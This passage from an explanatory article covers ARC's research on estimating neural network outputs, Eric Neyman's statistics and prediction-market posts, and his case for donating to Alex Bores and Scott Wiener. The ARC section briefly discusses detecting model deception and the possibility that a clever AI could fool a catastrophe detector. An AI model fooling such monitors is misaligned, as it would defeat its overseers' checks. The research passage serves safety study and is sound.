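The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed function to each sum. They used random weights and estimated a given network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve. Neyman is not an author, but they thank him for work that helped inspire the project and credit the 2025 post with the broader conjecture that a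 mechanistic method can match any method of estimation.

Their method, cumulant propagation, comes from an appendix to the 2022 paper. Cumulants are statistics that describe a set of random quantities. The first are averages, the second are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and computes each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. It ignores most cumulants above a chosen order, which amounts to assuming that there are no further correlations. On wide networks, it becomes more accurate as that order rises.

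Wu and colleagues proved that the method's computing time grows in proportion to n/ε², where n is the network's width and ε is the target error, if the number of layers is fixed and ε is small enough. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

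At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling at the highest order tested. The algorithm did especially well on rare events. An event with a probability well below 1 in 5,695 will usually not appear in 5,695 random samples. With the same amount of computation, the algorithm's typical error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

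These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In practice, some minor steps took up most of the running time, but the researchers expect better code to fix this. The result still shows that sampling, the usual method, is far from the best possible in at least one setting. However, that setting involves random networks, which have no goals, knowledge or hidden intentions.

### The gap between random and trained networks

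Training selects weights that work well together, so the correlations that the algorithm ignores may be the ones that matter. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because their guarantees no longer hold once the weights start to change. By late 2025, ARC had made what Neyman called substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second layer is trained.

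Mike Winer, one of the paper's authors, wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. He added that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks in AlgZoo, its collection of small trained models.

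Matolcsi doubted that the problem was even well defined. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the network explains them. ARC would have to accept the pattern as a brute fact. But if it could also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, its explanations would be useless for detecting deception. He saw no principled way to decide which patterns ARC could accept without explanation. He also feared that researchers would waste effort explaining things the model had not learned. If a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, researchers looking for an explanation might rediscover Newton's theory of gravity before they found anything about deception.

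An ARC researcher who answered him in 2025 at first hoped to set brute facts aside, but on reflection conceded that no realistic use of the work could avoid them. A bolder reply came in 2026, evidently from Christiano. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much losing its queen hurts a chess program's chances, and to accept brute facts only about data from the outside world. It would look for the simplest such facts, such as "Obama follows Barack". A claim like "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also now wants one explanation of the whole network, about as large as the network, instead of choosing which behaviours to explain. The estimator would use computing time to handle detail that has no pattern.

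This answers much of Matolcsi's objection in principle, but it does so by committing ARC to explain more. It also makes failure easier to recognise, because ARC can no longer dismiss a fact about a chess program as inexplicable.

Even with accurate estimates, a clever system might fool the catastrophe detector. The plan in the 2025 post relies on mechanistic anomaly detection to prevent this by flagging cases where an output looks safe for an unusual reason. Winer wrote that nobody had turned that hope into a precise conjecture, and that he could not begin to say how it would work.

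The plan also depends on access to training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. ARC therefore wants to watch structure form during training instead of searching for it afterwards. Matolcsi pointed out that a company might only adapt a model it had trained years earlier, and he believed ARC accepted that this could make the plan fail.

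Matolcsi put the ambitious plan's chance of working at about 0%, and reported that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. Christiano put it at 10%. By success he meant that ARC could automatically and efficiently find explanations of trained networks, including those trained on real-world data, and use them to answer questions that sampling cannot. He also thought that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

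## The Unexpected Values blog and political giving

Neyman was already writing Unexpected Values as a doctoral student. Some posts explain his research to non-specialists. Others are about statistics, prediction markets, career choices, elections and where to give money. Many of these use numerical estimates to answer questions that most people settle by instinct.

He has defended that habit on moral grounds. In a note on the EA Forum, Neyman objected to readers who ruled out in advance that harm to animals could outweigh saving children. If two things both matter, he wrote, there should be some numbers at which either could outweigh the other, and "sometimes you just have to do the math". One reader replied that a person can always rank one good above another and still value the second.

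### How much to believe a result

In *How much do you believe your results?*, Neyman (2023) asks the reader to imagine running a government programme that tests 2,000 health treatments. Their true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Each trial measures this quality plus random error, which also has a standard deviation of 1. The trials are unbiased, meaning that the average result of many repeats would be right. Yet when a treatment scores 4, the best guess at its true quality is 2.

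This is because a high score usually means that the treatment is good and that it also got lucky. If P is the score and σ is the standard deviation of the error, then

best guess at quality = P / (1 + σ²)

The fraction 1/(1 + σ²) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between treatments. When σ is 1, a treatment's expected quality is half its score. When σ is 3, it is a tenth, so even a score of 10, about the highest in the study, suggests a quality of 1, which is better than about 84% of treatments. If the average quality isn't zero, the same fraction applies to the score's distance from the average.

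When you don't know how noisy each trial was, a higher score can lower your best guess at a treatment's quality. Suppose half the trials have σ = 1 and half have σ = 3. A score of 2 is about equally likely to come from either kind, and the best guess is 0.60. A score of 4 has an 8% chance of coming from a precise trial, so the best guess falls to 0.53. In a more realistic version, where the noise can be any size, Neyman found that no score could convince him that a treatment was in the top quarter.

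These figures depend on the assumed bell curves, and he asked readers to consider what would happen if extremely good treatments were more common. Some kinds of uncertainty also don't call for a discount. In a comment, Neyman described a study that measures short-term effects perfectly but leaves long-term effects unknown. If the unknown effects average zero, the best guess is the measured value.

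### A market on the return of Jesus Christ

In March 2025, Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events with cryptocurrency, had a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. A "Yes" share would pay $1 if he did, so its price of about 3 cents looked like a 3% probability. In *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* (2025), Neyman tried to explain why anyone would pay that much.

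Sceptics did not push the price down to zero because the return was too low. To win about $13,000, they would have had to lock up more than $1 million until the end of the year, for a return of about 1%, which was less than US government bonds paid.

Explaining who was buying "Yes" was harder. Neyman doubted that the buyers were sincere believers, since few people back ridiculous beliefs with money on prediction markets. He also doubted that they expected Polymarket to settle the bet wrongly, which would have badly hurt its reputation, or that they were spending hundreds of dollars on a joke. His friend Jesse Richardson, who trades on Polymarket, suggested that they were betting on other traders' need for cash. If an exciting market opened later in the year, people holding "No" shares might want to sell them quickly to free up money. The price of "Yes" would then rise, perhaps to 6 cents,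 and its holders could double their money by selling before the bet was settled.

Something similar had happened in 2024. In late October, traders on Polymarket put Kamala Harris's chance of winning Kentucky, a safe Republican state, at about 0.3%. On election day the price rose to about 1.5% because traders wanted cash for other bets. Anyone who bought at the lower price and sold at the higher one got back about five times what they paid.

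The theory seems to be partly right. A well-known trader who knew the largest "Yes" holders said that it was part of the explanation, and that the rest was Polymarket's payments to people who keep offers open on both sides of a market. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) put the total bet over the year at $3.3 million. Neyman had also predicted that such a market would trade higher in an election year. The price in a successor market did rise, but Gizmodo attributed the rise to people who had placed side bets on whether the price would pass 5% and were pushing it up to win them.

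### The case for Bores and Wiener

Neyman applied the same kind of arithmetic to politics. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Neyman (2025) urged readers on 20 October to give to Bores, a New York state legislator who had announced his run for Congress that day. Neyman was a researcher at ARC at the time but wrote in a personal capacity. On 22 October he recommended Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for Nancy Pelosi's seat in San Francisco.

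Both men had written AI safety laws. Under Bores's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, companies that spent more than $100 million training a model had to follow a safety plan and report safety incidents. The act also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The governor signed a weaker version in December 2025. Wiener wrote SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, and then SB 53, a narrower transparency law that the governor signed. Neyman called SB 1047 his favourite AI safety bill and SB 53 the best one passed anywhere in the country.

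The seat Bores was running for was safely Democratic, so only the primary mattered. Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning it and estimated the value of a donation as follows.

1. There was a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes.
2. An extra vote would cost about $300 in advertising, so 1,000 votes would cost $300,000. Raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point would therefore cost about $190,000.
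3. Money given on the first day was worth 2.5 times as much as money given in 2026, and money given later in 2025 was worth twice as much. This brought the cost down to about $75,000 or $95,000.
4. A large fundraising total might provoke more spending by Leading the Future, a super PAC opposed to strict AI regulation. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on an election but can't coordinate with a candidate.) Neyman took off 10% for this, which gave final figures of $85,000 and $105,000.

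Early donations help a campaign more than later ones because politicians and unions prefer to endorse candidates who look able to win, and they judge this partly by fundraising. Campaigns announce their first-day totals and later file quarterly reports. A large total can also persuade potential rivals not to run.

The law limits each donor to $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election. Bores would have to return the second half if he lost the primary, but until then it would make his fundraising totals look stronger. Neyman therefore thought the second $3,500 was the better bargain for anyone who could afford it.

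He thought donating to Wiener on his first day was about 75% as good, mainly because Pelosi had not yet said whether she would retire. She announced her retirement soon afterwards.

### What the estimate depends on

The model's weakest estimate is the cost of a vote. Neyman started from $100, based on his intuition and figures that experts mention casually, and tripled it for an expensive, well-funded race. He admitted that he had no good source. Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the model with a range of values for most inputs and found that this one mattered most. Dickens thought the model's structure was reasonable, but was only 50% confident that the cost of one percentage point lay between $36,000 and $380,000. Neyman's equivalent range for first-day donations was $40,000 to $170,000.

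Dickens also pointed out that winning the election is not the real goal, and that the effect on AI risk is much harder to estimate. Neyman had made a rough estimate, guessing that wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government would change the risk of an existential catastrophe by 5 percentage points, that Congress accounts for 10% of those decisions, and that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He then doubled the result because Bores might later hold higher office, which gave a reduction in risk of 1 in 5,000 if Bores won. On that basis, a first-day donation of $7,000 would have lowered the risk by about 1 in 6 million. Every factor in this second calculation is a personal judgement.

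In December 2025 Neyman wrote that giving to Bores that month was about 25 times better than giving to standard AI safety charities such as the Long-Term Future Fund. For donors who cared only about preventing an AI takeover, he guessed it was about 10 times better.

The gap between the two figures comes from his view of the long-term future. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 75%, but the chance that the future goes extremely well if we avoid one at only 20%, and he thinks most of the possible value lies in those extremely good futures. The chance of such a future is the product of the two probabilities, so raising the second by one percentage point does 3.75 times as much good as raising the first by the same amount. He wants "smart, sane, and selfless" people to make the most important decisions about advanced AI, and Bores had struck him as competent and honest.

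Someone who thinks a takeover is 90% likely would reach the opposite conclusion, because at those odds lowering the takeover risk by a point is worth twice as much as raising the quality of the future by a point. Another reader objected that people disagree far more about what makes a future good than about which disasters to avoid.

As in Neyman's argument about health trials, when someone compares many ways of giving and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is probably too high unless they have already discounted it. Political operatives told Neyman that early money was worth two to four times as much as later money, and he discounted this by using the low end, because they have a reason to exaggerate. But the December note gives no calculation for the 25 or the 10, so readers can't tell whether he discounted those as well.

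In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, published in April, Neyman (2026) raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30%. But he now thought that $3,500 would gain Bores about five votes rather than twelve, and would raise his chance of winning by only a little over 0.01 percentage points. Raising that chance by one percentage point therefore cost roughly four times as much as on the first day. Part of the change was expected, because the last fundraising report before the primary had passed. The rest came about because spending was heavier than Neyman had predicted and he had slightly less faith in advertising, though a closer race partly offset these effects.

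### Objections to the donations and the laws

Political donations in the United States are public, and Neyman suspected that the Trump administration was turning down job applicants who had given to Democrats. He advised people with a realistic chance of a federal job in the next few years not to donate. For others, he weighed the benefit of donating against the risk of losing a government job. He judged that a policy of giving to Bores and similar future candidates was worth as much as a 0.2-percentage-point rise in Bores's chance of winning. He estimated a 10% chance that a record of such donations would prevent a technical researcher from getting a government job. Let p be the chance that the researcher will seek one, and r the good they would do in it as a fraction of the good Bores would do in Congress. The expected loss is then 0.1 × p × r, which is smaller than the benefit if p × r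 is below 2%. He estimated that p × r was at most 0.3% for a typical technical researcher. For policy researchers the limit was 1%, and he thought the decision was close for many of them.

Marcus Abramovitch replied on the EA Forum that nobody looks up donations. Another reader, who had heard from people in government that the administration was checking, called this advice irresponsible. Abramovitch softened his claim a little but still thought that few people should hold back from donating.

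Donors may also misjudge a candidate. One LessWrong reader was troubled that Bores had praised SB 53 as a way to "win the AI race", since a candidate who wants to win the race may not want to slow it down. Neyman relied mainly on Bores's record. Bores had pushed the RAISE Act through despite heavy lobbying, and policy experts who had worked with him told Neyman that he understood the technical details. This is better evidence than campaign promises, though it comes largely from people who wanted the same law.

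Neyman was uneasy about asking strangers for $7,000 on the day they first heard of a candidate, and called it "a big, unfair ask". He told anyone who felt unable to judge the case that day to wait, even though a later donation would do about 20% less good. He also asked readers to send him arguments against donating, and replaced his EA Forum post with a link to his blog to make clear that he was not speaking for the effective altruism movement.

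All of this assumes that the laws are good. Opponents say they burden business and slow innovation. The governor of California vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought it too broad, and Leading the Future wants a single national framework instead of separate state laws. Gounardes and Bores (2025) argue in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that developers can comply, noting that dozens of them had voluntarily signed up to similar European rules. That is a fair reply on feasibility, but it does not settle whether states should write the rules. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* raised the opposite concern, that the Act might not apply to anything, since the largest AI companies are headquartered in California.

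### The working group and the 2026 elections

In autumn 2025 Neyman began to assemble a working group to find and rank political donations by how much they would improve the long-term future. In *Coming Around To Political Donations*, Jeff Kaufman (2026) described how Neyman had influenced his giving. He read Neyman's analysis, talked to Bores and donated. He then gave to several other candidates on the advice of the Secure AI Project, Neyman's group and other effective altruists who follow politics. Most of the candidates were Democrats, though he said this was not his aim.

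Kaufman had already given to one such campaign, that of Carrick Flynn, who worked on pandemic preparedness and lost despite ample funding. Kaufman concluded that donors should look for early signs that voters like a candidate, such as having won local office, as Bores had.

Kaufman made politics his main form of giving because of the limit on campaign contributions. Charities can't legally give to candidates, and a billionaire can give a campaign no more than Kaufman can, so ordinary donors can fill a gap that large ones can't. He still found the change somewhat depressing, because it took him further from helping the world's poorest people. Outsiders can't easily check the group's advice, since Neyman considers most of the opportunities too sensitive to discuss in public and offers detailed recommendations only on request.

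Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that super PACs in favour of AI safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million supporting Bores, while Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million in support of Lasher. In a debate covered by Fortune (2026), Lasher suggested that Bores would be beholden to his big tech backers.

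Neyman thought Leading the Future's attacks had helped Bores by bringing him favourable press coverage. An ally, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, made the same argument in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and said Bores had come within a few thousand votes of winning. If so, the margin was larger than the 1,000 votes in Neyman's model, and a few more donations would not have changed the result. The loss is weak evidence about the accuracy of Neyman's forecast, since a candidate with a 30% chance usually loses.

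A bigger problem for the estimate is that the winner, Lasher, also supported AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and after his victory he promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores. Electing Bores instead would therefore have made less difference than if he had faced an opponent of regulation. The difference could still have been large, because Neyman expected Bores to make AI safety a priority and to become a leading voice on it among House Democrats.

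Wiener defeated Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed, in November 2026, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). He takes over Pelosi's seat in January 2027. Wiener was already well known in the city and a strong fundraiser, so his victory does not show that the donations made a difference.
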